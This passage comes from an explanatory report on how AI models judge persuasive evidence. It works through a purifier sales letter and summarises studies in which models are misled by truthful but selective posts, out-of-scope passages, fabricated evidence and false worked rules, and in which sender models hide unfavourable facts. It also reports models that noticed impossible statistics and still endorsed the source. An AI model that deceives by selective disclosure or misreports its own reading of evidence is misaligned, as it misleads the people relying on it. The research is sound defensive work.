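The four supported claims, A to D, establish none of these links. A board member who reads that asthma is common (A) and that filters reduce particles (C) may conclude that purifiers prevent absences caused by asthma. But the letter doesn't say how many absences asthma causes, or whether cleaner air would prevent them. The official guidance (D) is real, but the letter uses it outside its scope. The guidance favours ventilation, which brings in outside air, while a purifier filters air already in the room. The board could follow the guidance by opening windows.

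The second link needs a comparison, and the company had one available. The company took its January absence rate of 8.0% from the district's published table, which also gives a rate of 5.9% for May.

District: (8.0 − 5.9) ÷ 8.0 = 26% fall

Pilot classrooms: (8.0 − 5.5) ÷ 8.0 = 31% fall

Absences fell by 31% in the classrooms with purifiers, but they also fell by 26% across the district, where the other classrooms had none. Colds and flu are more common in winter, so absences should fall by May anyway. That leaves only 5 of the 31 percentage points that the purifiers could explain.

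If the pilot classrooms held 1,000 pupils, 80 would be absent on a typical day in January and 55 in May. The letter credits the purifiers with the whole drop of 25. But at the district's May rate, 59 pupils would have been absent anyway, so the purifiers could explain only about 4 of the 25.

The same point follows from the likelihood ratio. A large fall between January and May was likely whether or not the purifiers worked, so the fall by itself should hardly raise anyone's confidence in G. Any evidence for G has to come from the gap between 5.5% and 5.9%.

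This comparison assumes that the pilot classrooms would otherwise have followed the district's pattern, which might be wrong if the company picked classrooms with unusually healthy pupils. It also assumes that the 8.0% starting rate was for those classrooms, which the letter leaves unclear. The district's average also includes the pilot classrooms. If they make up a tenth of the district, the rate in the other classrooms was about 5.94%, so the true gap is slightly wider than it looks. The board can avoid this last problem by asking the district for the January and May rates in classrooms without purifiers.

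The purifiers may still work, but the letter's main evidence that they do is the 31% fall, and most of that fall happened everywhere.

### How often models fall for true statements

Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie to measure whether automatic checkers can detect when the order of events in a summary is misleading. It contains 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books, along with misleading versions that keep the events but change their order. The score, AUC-ROC, is the chance that a checker rates an accurate summary above a misleading one, so guessing scores 50%.

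| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| FActScore, which checks atomic facts one by one | 50.45% |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole summary | 64.23% |
| DoveScore, which checks facts and then the order of events | 65.25% |

FActScore did no better than guessing because splitting the text discarded information that the checker needed. The model's ability doesn't explain the result, since all three methods used GPT-4o mini. DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' own method, restores the order of events but does only slightly better than the same model reading the whole text. It also wouldn't help with an omission or a selective comparison. The test is limited because a language model wrote the misleading versions and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024.

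In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on sets of truthful social media posts about six real news events. Each set suggested a rumour that no single post established. The 1,090 rumours were either false or unverified. When asked whether the posts supported the rumour, twelve of the 14 models answered yes more than 65% of the time. The rates ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku.

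One set of posts about the 2015 attack on the newspaper Charlie Hebdo in Paris placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, at the scene when the attack began and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order in which people died. It gave its reading of the posts a confidence of 0.92.

More reasoning and more reviewers did little to help. Asking two small models to reason step by step raised their acceptance of rumours about this attack by 3.1 and 6.8 percentage points. When Hu and colleagues ran each model five times per rumour and took a majority vote, the models still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model, acting as judge, saw the posts and all five reports and accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. Five reports based on the same posts are not five independent pieces of evidence, because they share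 any gap in the posts.

The newest of the 14 models, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out in October 2025 and had the lowest rate, so current models may do better. They may also do better on a single letter than on scattered posts.

Hu and colleagues then tried a remedy called Grounded Monitor. A model judges whether each post, if accurate, would establish the claim or only make it plausible. If the posts suggest the claim but none would establish it, the monitor warns the model reading them, which can then answer "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false". This raised accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four small open models.

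Some of that gain may come from the models accepting fewer claims overall, true or false. The test used 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and it counted both "false" and "uncertain" as correct answers to a rumour, so a model that accepted nothing would score 66%. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the easier of two versions of the test, and lower on the other. When a claim was true, the monitor found a post that established it only 39% of the time. One reason is that it judges each post separately, so it can miss a conclusion that two posts support jointly.

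True facts can mislead in a similar way when applied outside their scope. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 959 multiple-choice questions, each with a short passage. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 when the passage correctly gives the rate for 2016. The results below cover questions that the models had answered correctly without a passage.

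| Passage | Misled when given the passage alone | Misled when also given the correct passage |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about another time, place or entity | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False, about the right one | 75.4% | 21.0% |

One model, OLMo-2-13B, accounts for much of the 29.3%. The true passages misled it 72.8% of the time, against an average of 20.6% for the other five. All six models are fairly small and had to answer without reasoning first.

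Wang and colleagues also asked separately whether the true passage applied to the question, and the models correctly said no in only 62.4% of cases. When given the passage, the models still chose the wrong answer on 20.3% of the questions where they had said no.

Supplying the correct passage worked far better, so finding the missing comparison is worth the effort. An assistant that tells the board about the 5.9% rate in May gives it a figure to compare with the 31%, which a general warning about the letter would not do.

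Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter instruction, which told the models to use only passages that applied, ignore their own knowledge, and say they had insufficient information if no passage applied. With the true but out-of-scope passage, wrong answers of the kind it suggested fell by about half, to 15.1%. But "insufficient information" answers rose from 12.2% to 77.9%, and correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. The models were mostly following the instruction, but this usually leaves a user who needs an answer without one.

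### When filling a gap becomes an error

It may seem unreasonable to expect readers to check every link, since no text states everything. If a friend writes "It rained all day and the match was off", you don't ask for proof that the rain was the reason. Hu and colleagues say that people understand stories by inferring links between events. Some sound conclusions also need several pieces of evidence. For example, it takes two altitude readings from different times to show that a plane descended quickly.

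Models can make this kind of inference. When Hu and colleagues gave three small models evidence that established a conclusion in several steps, the models accepted the conclusion at least 96.8% of the time. But models also accept many conclusions that the evidence only suggests.

Whether a text supports a conclusion or only suggests it depends on what else could explain the text. Another of Hu and colleagues' examples is the claim that an airport has closed. Posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers make a closure plausible, but the same posts would appear on any day with bad delays. If the airport has twenty such days for every day it closes, and the posts look the same on both kinds of day, the chance that it has closed is 1 in 21, or about 5%. An accurate official notice would establish the closure, because such a notice would almost never appear if the airport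 were open.

By this standard, readers can safely infer that rain stopped the match, because few other things call off a match on a very wet day. But a drop in absences doesn't show that the purifiers worked, because the end of winter would have caused most of that drop anyway. Readers make an error when they treat an unstated link as established even though a likely alternative would have produced much the same text.

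A story's coherence is a poor test of whether its facts support its conclusion. Hu and colleagues found that removing the most persuasive post from a misleading set reversed a model's verdict more often than removing a random one (15.5% of sets against 4.8%). But stories with sound evidence also contained posts that swayed the models far more than others. Finding the sentence that persuades a reader therefore shows where to look, but the reader still has to check whether that sentence establishes anything.

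A reasonable inference can also become an error when the assistant restates it. "The purifiers may have helped" is a fair guess from the letter. If the assistant writes "the purifiers helped" in a summary, the next reader cannot tell that the link came from the assistant. The assistant can prevent this by recording which links the document states and which ones it added itself.

The assistant's reading of what a document implies is also an inference, and it can be unfair to the author. H is a reasonable reading of a letter that ends with an offer to sell. If the district's health office had published the same facts without an offer, those facts might not imply anything about a purchase. The assistant would be more accurate if it told the board that the letter "may leave the impression" that purifiers are the best use of the money than if it said the company claims this. How much to read into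 the company's silence about May depends partly on the company's motives.

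## Checking the figures and evidence

One search for the district's May absence rate changed the case for buying, because it showed that absences fell 26% across the district. Most checks are less useful, and an assistant with limited time has to choose which ones to do.

### What to check first

An assistant should check a claim only if some possible result would change what the user does. It should start with the claim the user's decision depends on, if a check could change that claim's label.

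In the purifier brief, B is easy to check, but the district's table already supports it, and the board would decide the same way if the rate were 7.9%. The decision depends on G, but a search is unlikely to settle it directly, because nobody else has studied these purifiers in these classrooms. F is a better claim to check, because G depends on it and the district keeps attendance records. Asking for the January and May figures from the 40 pilot classrooms could move F to "supported" or show that it is false.

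Suppose the purchase would cost $200,000, and there is a 10% chance that the records would show no fall and stop the board from wasting the money. Checking the records then saves $20,000 on average and takes perhaps an hour, while checking B saves nothing.

Models often check more than is worthwhile. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studied this with a game called MixTalk. One model, the sender, is given 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It chooses which facts to state, truthfully or not, and adds a short persuasive note. Another model, the receiver, estimates all the facts. Only half of them can be checked, and the receiver can make between two and eight checks, losing points for each one. If a fully reliable check exposes a lie, the sender gets no points for persuasion.

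These are the receivers' results in the version with 12 facts:

| Receiver | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

Apart from rounding, the score is accuracy minus cost. The receivers were about equally accurate, so almost all the difference in their scores came from cost. The accuracy figures are slightly too high, because a receiver that caught a lie with a reliable check got full marks on the whole case. GPT-5-mini scored best but also rejected true claims more than any other receiver.

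Two of the ten game designs include decoys, which are checks that use up the budget and reveal little. Easily checked facts such as A to D can have the same effect in a persuasive document, whether or not the author intends it.

Mahmud and colleagues told Grok how often the best receivers had checked each kind of claim and suggested a spending limit. In the larger game, this guidance cut Grok's checking costs by 18.7% and raised its score by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy. The gains were slight in the smaller game.

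In another version, the receiver could see whether anything the sender disclosed was true. The sender mostly stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead. A company that expects a careful reader has the same incentive, so an assistant should reserve some of its effort for finding facts that a document leaves out.

### The interval in the purifier brief

Some checks need only arithmetic on the figures in the document. They take almost no effort, so an assistant can do them before it searches for anything.

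The company reports a fall of 31%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30.9% to 31.1%. The rates it gives, 8.0% and 5.5%, imply a fall of 31.25%, which is outside the interval. Rounding could explain this, because the company may have used unrounded rates, and rates that round to 8.0% and 5.5% could give a fall anywhere from 30.2% to 32.3%. The interval is still narrow enough to need a closer look.

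The pilot covered 40 classrooms, which won't all have improved by the same amount. Suppose the falls in individual classrooms have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, meaning that they typically differ from the average by about that much. The uncertainty of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of classrooms, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side:

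margin = 1.96 × 20 ÷ √40 ≈ 6.2 points

If the standard deviation is 20 points, a believable interval for 40 classrooms would run from about 25% to 37%, and the company would have needed about 154,000 classrooms to get a margin of 0.1 points. To get that margin from 40 classrooms, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.3 points (0.1 × √40 ÷ 1.96).

The figure of 20 is an assumption, but a standard deviation of 0.3 points isn't realistic for any school. A class of 25 pupils has 500 pupil-days in a month of 20 school days, so a rate of 8.0% in January means 40 absences. One more absence in May would change that classroom's percentage fall by 2.5 points, about eight times the standard deviation that the printed interval requires. If every absence were independent, chance alone would give a standard deviation of roughly 17 points. The real figure is probably higher, because illness lasts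 for days and spreads between classmates.

The company might have an innocent explanation. If it counted every absence in the 40 classrooms, it knows the fall in absences there almost exactly, and the interval may describe only counting errors. But the board is deciding about the other classrooms, so the variation between classrooms matters.

The 5 points left after the seasonal fall are also within the wider margin of 6.2 points. If the district's 26% is exact, the extra fall in the pilot classrooms could be anything from about −1 to 11 points. The pilot results are therefore consistent with the purifiers doing nothing or working quite well.

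An assistant should assess the interval separately from the rest of F. The only evidence for the fall from 8.0% to 5.5% is still the company's own statement. That statement isn't enough to support the interval, because the pilot could not have produced an estimate that precise. The board can ask the company how it calculated the interval.

### Spotting a flaw and trusting the source anyway

A model that can do this calculation may not do it while working on another task. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models notice impossible statistics and whether noticing them changes their answers.

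They wrote workplace message threads in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party disagree about a number. The threads cover venture capital (what share of customers a company keeps), marketing (the return on advertising) and public health (how common a disease is). At the end of each thread, someone asks the AI assistant for its best estimate.

Only the analyst's message changes in style. It can be a bare estimate or describe a sound method with valid statistics, impossible statistics or none. In two other versions, the analyst uses technical jargon from a method that doesn't suit the question.

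To measure how far the model followed the analyst, Pradhan and Goley used a source preference index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

The index runs from 0, where the model's estimate matches the average of the other sources, to 1, where it matches the analyst's figure. In one thread, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst gave 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52% to 55%, an index of 0.82 to 0.91, although it had called the analyst's interval suspicious in its reasoning.

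Some of the flaws are harder to spot than others. The venture capital analyst gives an interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts, but an interval that narrow would need a sample in the millions. The public health analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater readings and clinical cases. Pradhan and Goley call this impossible, saying that measurement error caps the correlation at about 0.75. But they also cite published values of up to 0.87, so the cap can't be strict, and 0.97 is better described as implausible.

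In the marketing case, the flaw is the reported p-value of 0.00003. A p-value here is the probability of a result at least this strong if the advertising had no effect. The analyst compared 14 regions, which can be divided into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways, so a test that compares the actual division with all the others can't give a p-value below 1 in 3,432, or about 0.0003. But the message doesn't mention that kind of test, so a model that accepts the figure hasn't clearly made a mistake.

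When the six models reviewed the analyst's claim alone, they identified the impossible interval 95% to 100% of the time. Five of them identified the correlation at least 75% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so 20% of the time. None identified the p-value more than 23% of the time. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so a criticism meant little unless it named the right flaw.

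In the threads, the flaws mattered much less. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to a sound method increased the analyst's influence on the estimate. Adding impossible statistics had about 74% of that effect. In a made-up example, if the method alone gave an influence index of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.50, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.47. Unsuitable jargon added almost no influence, so the models judged methods to some extent.

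The 74% is an average over the three fields, and it hides a better result for the clearest flaw. Pradhan and Goley also report the analyst's share of the total influence on each model's estimate, where 25% would mean equal weight for all four sources. These are the venture capital figures, which cover threads where the analyst had allies as well as those where it had none:

| Model | Sound method, no statistics | With the impossible interval | With a valid interval |
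|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 44% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 46% | 62% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 51% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 43% | 48% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 40% | 44% |

Pradhan and Goley write that a rational reader would give a source no more credit for impossible statistics than for none. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 nearly met that standard here. When asked to name the most credible source, Opus treated impossible statistics as worse than none, choosing the analyst 94% of the time without statistics and 52% of the time with the impossible interval.

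In marketing and public health, by contrast, the flawed statistics gave the analyst at least as much influence as the valid ones in every model. The public health result is the stronger evidence of a gap between models' ability to spot flaws and their use of that ability. Opus identified the problem with the correlation in 96% of reviews, yet the analyst's share of influence rose from 75% with the valid figure to 84% with the flawed one.

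The models' written reasoning shows some of what happened. In venture capital, Opus questioned the impossible interval in 15% of threads, Haiku in 24% and Sonnet in 29%. After questioning it, they still endorsed the analyst in 65%, 77% and 48% of cases respectively. Opus once described the interval as "extraordinarily narrow", then called the analyst's figure the most rigorous and adopted it outright. (Another model classified the reasoning, and it agreed only moderately with a human about what counts as questioning.)

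An assistant can sometimes endorse the analyst even after spotting the flaw, because a study of 2,400 accounts may still be the best source in the thread even if someone got the interval wrong. But the bad interval should not add to the analyst's credibility. For the purifier brief, this means the board can keep the 31% as the company's claim while ignoring the precision attached to it.

Pradhan and Goley then used probes to study two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as "these statistics are impossible", from a model's internal activity. They trained each probe on one field and tested it on another, using a score on which guessing gets 0.5. The probes scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo on whether the method suited the question, but 0.52 and 0.56 on whether the statistics were valid.

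When the models read the claim alone, the probes for valid statistics did much better, at 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley conclude that combining sources suppresses the signal. That conclusion needs qualifying, because their scoring for claims read alone counts a consistently wrong probe as right, and several probes gave reversed answers when moved between public health and the other fields. The models therefore had signals for particular flaws but no common signal for "invalid". In OLMo, a probe trained and tested on venture capital threads still separated impossible intervals from valid ones almost perfectly (0.995), so that information survived. Other tests suggested that the models failed to use it. In Qwen, valid and impossible statistics affected the estimate through nearly the same internal steps, and no component counteracted the impossible ones.

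The problem remained when the models reasoned before answering, and further training didn't remove it in OLMo. Over four stages of training, OLMo got better at telling suitable methods from unsuitable ones, with the difference in the index rising from 0.44 to 0.61. The difference between valid and impossible statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06.

### Whether prompts produce only blanket scepticism

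Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the models' instructions. The first, to think critically about all sources, changed little. The second was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the kinds of flaw used in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for its sample. They conclude that prompts produce "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment", because models that became less trusting of impossible statistics also became less trusting of valid ones.

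Their own results are more encouraging than that. This table gives the source preference index before and after the checklist, in threads where the analyst stood alone:

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
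| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The checklist improved discernment, meaning the tendency to trust good evidence more than bad, in all six models. GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics fell by 0.22 and its reliance on valid ones by only 0.04, so the checklist did not simply make it sceptical of everything. Pradhan and Goley also set a stricter test, which requires a prompt to lower trust in the impossible figures without lowering trust in the valid ones. The checklist technically passes with Haiku, but Haiku's reliance on impossible figures fell by only 0.01.

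The checklist still has serious drawbacks. Sonnet's reliance on valid statistics fell from 0.72 to 0.42, so a user would lose a lot of good evidence. Qwen and OLMo relied more on both valid and invalid statistics. The writer of such a checklist also has to know in advance which flaws to expect. The more realistic instruction to verify each source's statistics clearly improved discernment only in Opus, whose reliance fell by 0.24 on impossible figures and 0.05 on valid ones. In Sonnet, OLMo and GPT-5.4, reliance on valid figures fell nearly as much as reliance on impossible ones, or slightly more.

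### Evidence that someone has made up

Checking the arithmetic can reveal an impossible interval but not an invented quotation. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to false claims backed by fabricated evidence.

Researchers had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on real news articles, in versions that were easy, moderately hard or hard to spot. It also wrote three pieces of supporting evidence for each claim. One copy of the model drafted the evidence, then another criticised its authenticity and a third rewrote it in response, for up to five rounds.

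One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones across Latin America. The first draft of the evidence was a social media comment from someone surprised by the news. After three rounds, the evidence had become a segment on Chile's national broadcaster that included interviews with local astronomers. Across the whole collection, the share of evidence that named one of five major news outlets rose from 0.8% to 26.5% over those rounds, and the share that contained a date or time rose from 3.8% to 43.8%.

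Models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. With no evidence, GPT-5 gave the hardest false claims an average of 1.94. The first drafts of the evidence lowered this to 1.72, but three rounds of rewriting raised it to 3.91. Across the seven models tested (one counted twice, with and without reasoning), refined evidence raised belief by an average of 93.0%. The model tested both ways was about 23% more credulous with reasoning on.

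Some increase in belief is reasonable. The models were prompted to judge each claim on the evidence provided, and if the broadcaster had interviewed those astronomers, a reader should take the claim more seriously. But the text alone can't show whether the interviews took place. An assistant has to find the original broadcast or treat the evidence as the author's word. If the purifier company had quoted an unnamed university review in support of G, G would not count as "supported" until someone found the review.

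Wan and colleagues also found that, in 29% of 800 cases, fabricated evidence changed GPT-5's advice on questions such as whether to get vaccinated. But they chose cases in which the evidence had already fooled GPT-5, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

As a remedy, the researchers had a separate model read each piece of evidence first, explain how it might influence belief in the claim, and attach a warning. Average belief fell by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models involved. GPT-5's belief in the hardest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, but only to 3.37 when GPT-5 wrote its own. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because it had also written the fabricated evidence.

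The experiment can't show whether the warnings improved discernment, because every claim in it was false. A model that treated every claim as suspect would have scored just as well. The instructions could produce this result, because they call for a warning whenever the evidence implies that the claim is true, which sound evidence also does. In the purifier brief, the same instructions could lead a model to put a warning on the district's attendance table.

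### Worked examples of a false rule

A document can also mislead by showing the reader a wrong way to calculate something. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FakeContext-Bench, which tests this with 3,500 questions based on 700 false theories in subjects from physics to history.

In one question, someone presents a personal theory that force equals mass times final speed divided by time, and works through three examples. The task is to find the actual force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The theory gives 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 8 newtons, because force depends on the change in speed rather than the final speed.

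Li and colleagues score each model by the share of its answers that match reality, counting only answers that match either reality or the false theory. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.08%. The five other leading models scored between 13.56% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 44.78% (Kimi K3).

In the Qwen3 family, the score fell from 27.58% for the smallest model tested to 24.12% for the largest, with 14 billion parameters, while the ability to learn sound rules from examples rose from 44.85% to 72.25%. Li and colleagues call this an inverse trend, but the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 27.66% and 27.51%, so almost all of the drop came between 8 and 14 billion parameters. The results support the weaker conclusion that size alone doesn't help.

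The examples did more harm than the theory's description. Removing the examples raised the Qwen3 models' scores by an average of 29.83 points, while removing the description raised them by 7.53. Training on a mixture of rules that applied and rules that didn't also helped, raising the largest Qwen3 model's score to 36.87% and making it better at learning sound rules.

These questions are very different from sales letters, and some models may have assumed that the user wanted the theory applied. But an assistant can learn a false rule from a sales letter in the same way. Suppose the purifier company had listed January and May absence rates for three other schools and called the whole drop at each school the "purifier effect". If the board then asked an assistant for the purifier effect in its own pilot, the assistant might follow the examples, ignore the change of season, and answer 31%.

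### Checking each figure before combining the evidence

The natural remedy is to check each important figure separately, write down the result, and then weigh the document as a whole. None of these experiments tested that procedure, so we can only infer that it would help. Pradhan and Goley had models review claims and combine sources as separate tasks, but they never gave the review results to the model combining the sources. With their checklist, a model did both tasks at once. The warnings in Wan and colleagues' experiment came from a separate step, but that experiment included no true claims for comparison.

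The inference has some support, since all six models nearly always caught the impossible interval when shown it alone. But models sometimes noted the source's flaw while reasoning and endorsed the source anyway, so they might also ignore a note from an earlier check.

It is safer to remove a figure that failed the check before the model weighs the evidence. Pradhan and Goley's messages without statistics show roughly what to expect, because only the method influenced the analyst in those cases. For the purifier brief, the assistant would pass on "absences fell 31%, according to the company" without the interval, and separately tell the board why it removed the interval.

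All six models found fault with every valid claim when asked to review it for "any statistical issues", so a general request for problems could discredit good figures along with bad ones. It is better to ask a question with a numerical answer, such as "How wide should a 95% interval be for 40 classrooms if their results vary by 20 points?" The assistant, or a short program, can then compare the answer, 6.2, with the printed 0.1.

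## Judging how reliable the source is

Only the company has counted absences in the pilot classrooms. Until the district produces its own records, the board's confidence in F depends on how much it can trust the company. An assistant can often learn a lot about a company or a news site, but judging how reliable a source is doesn't establish whether any particular claim it makes is true.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

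Intelligence officers have this problem with every informant. British naval intelligence developed a way of handling it during the Second World War, now known as the Admiralty code, and NATO still uses a version of it. An officer gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information:

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
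| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

(These letters are unrelated to the ones labeling the claims in the purifier brief.) If an informant with a history of false reports says that a bridge is down, and aerial photographs confirm it, the report is an E1. A report from a usually reliable informant that contradicts all the other evidence is a B5.

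The last grade on each scale means "unknown", not "worst". A board that has never dealt with the purifier company should grade it F, because an E requires a history of bad reports. That letter applies to the whole brief, but the number changes from claim to claim:

| Claim in the purifier brief | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A to D, the background facts | 1 | Independent evidence confirms them |
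| E, the pilot took place | 2 | A company is unlikely to invent a pilot in the reader's own classrooms |
| F, absences fell from 8.0% to 5.5% | 3 | The district saw a similar fall, but nobody else has counted these classrooms |
| The interval of 30.9 to 31.1 | 5 | Forty classrooms can't give that much precision |
| G, the purifiers caused the fall | 6 | The figures fit a useless purifier and a fairly good one |

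The code's top grade for information is based on corroboration, while the next four are based on likelihood, so a claim that three websites copied from one press release can look like a 1. A single reliability grade also doesn't show whether a source is careless or dishonest. But the code does stop a reader from marking every claim in a letter up or down together.

### Leaving the page

The document itself is a poor basis for the letter grade, because its author chose the logo, the tone, the footnotes and the description of who they are.

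For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates think aloud as they evaluated unfamiliar live websites. In one task, participants compared an article on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, with one from the American College of Pediatricians. The College has a similar name and a professional-looking site, but it is a far smaller group that broke away in 2002 after the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples.

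All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Only half of the historians did, and 64% of the students chose the College. The historians and students mostly read "vertically", staying on the site to study its design, its references and its account of itself. The fact-checkers read "laterally", leaving within moments to open new tabs and search for what other people had written about the organisation. They also scanned a page of search results before clicking anything, while others tended to click one of the first links. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in much less time.

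Another task used minimumwage.com, a site with research-style articles against raising the minimum wage. It belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which sounds like a research centre. Reading the articles would not reveal the institute's link to Berman and Company, a public relations firm that has worked for the restaurant industry, but searching for the institute's name would.

The sample was small, and the fact-checkers do this for a living. Lateral reading also only helps a reader judge the source. The College's article on bullying could be accurate throughout, so a reader who learns about the split still has to check the article's claims.

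An assistant with a search tool can read laterally in seconds. For the purifier brief, it would search for the company's name, set aside the company's pages and look for earlier customers. If it found that another district had hosted a pilot and published attendance figures that matched the company's, the company would deserve a reliability grade of C or B instead of F. Claim F would then be more believable, though it would still rest on the company's word.

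Researchers have tried to automate judgments of source reliability. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024), Michael Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 "media background checks", short summaries of an outlet's history, leanings and reliability, from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website. Schlichtkrull then used language models to write such checks. The models did much better with search than without it, and the finished checks helped both human readers and models that were answering questions from retrieved pages. Search should help most with new outlets, because a model's training data can't cover a site that appeared after training ended.

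### Whether models trust reliable sources more

A background check is useful only if the model acts on it. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in about 670,000 trials, using a benchmark called Learn2Discern.

In each trial, the model first answers a question that has a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. The experimenters then tell it that a named news site gave a certain figure and ask for its answer now. They make that figure by multiplying the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three, so about one claim in five is true. They use 132 real sites at three levels of popularity, half with high reliability scores and half with low. Each score combines several published sets of ratings.

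Two quantities describe what happens:

update = |first answer − second answer|

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

If the truth is 100 and the model first answers 70, a site that gives 100 offers an improvement of 30, while a site that gives 50 offers one of −20. Source discernment is the rank correlation between the update and the site's reliability, and truth discernment is the rank correlation between the update and the improvement. Both run from −1 to 1, and a model that ignored reliability or truth would score 0 on the corresponding measure. Correct defence is how often a model that was right at first keeps its answer when shown a wrong one.

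| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment, though even an ideal reader would score well below 1. Updates are measured in the units of the question, so a question about populations produces far larger updates than one about percentages, whatever the source. And in more than a third of trials the model's first answer was already right, so it should have kept that answer regardless of the source. A second measure avoids the problem of units by comparing a more reliable and a less reliable site on the same question with the same error. Models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51% to 52% of the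 time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance.

The models responded more to a site's popularity (a correlation of 0.07) than to its reliability (0.03). Both correlations are tiny, but the greater response to popularity is worrying because a popular site can be inaccurate. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

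When a model's first answer was wrong and it changed its answer, it moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it (22.1% of all trials against 21.3%). This is partly because the study was designed so that four in five claims were false, a higher share than on real news sites.

Newer models improved clearly on truth discernment but not consistently on source discernment, where GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o. A model that reasons better can tell that a figure is implausible, but it can't work out a small news site's reputation by reasoning. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so later models may have improved, though the trend up to GPT-5 gives little reason to expect it.

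A model can fail by misjudging the source or by not using its own judgement. To separate the two, the researchers asked models to rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again. These ratings correlated 0.41 with the published scores, so the models had a moderately good idea of which sites were reliable. Their updates correlated 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.089 with the published scores. The models therefore misjudged many sites and only partly used their own judgements, even though they were told to update more for reliable sources. Pradhan and Goley found much the same with statistics, where models spotted a flaw but still relied on the source.

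Source discernment didn't change when the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that the models themselves had found the claim through a web search. This suggests that the models weren't just treating "this site said so" as hearsay.

Some instructions helped:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rate the source's reliability, then update accordingly | Better source discernment |
| Decide first whether the original answer was correct | Models kept correct answers more often |
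| Think step by step | Better results on two measures of truth |
| Treat the task as Bayesian updating, weighted by reliability | Better source discernment, but models gave up more correct answers |

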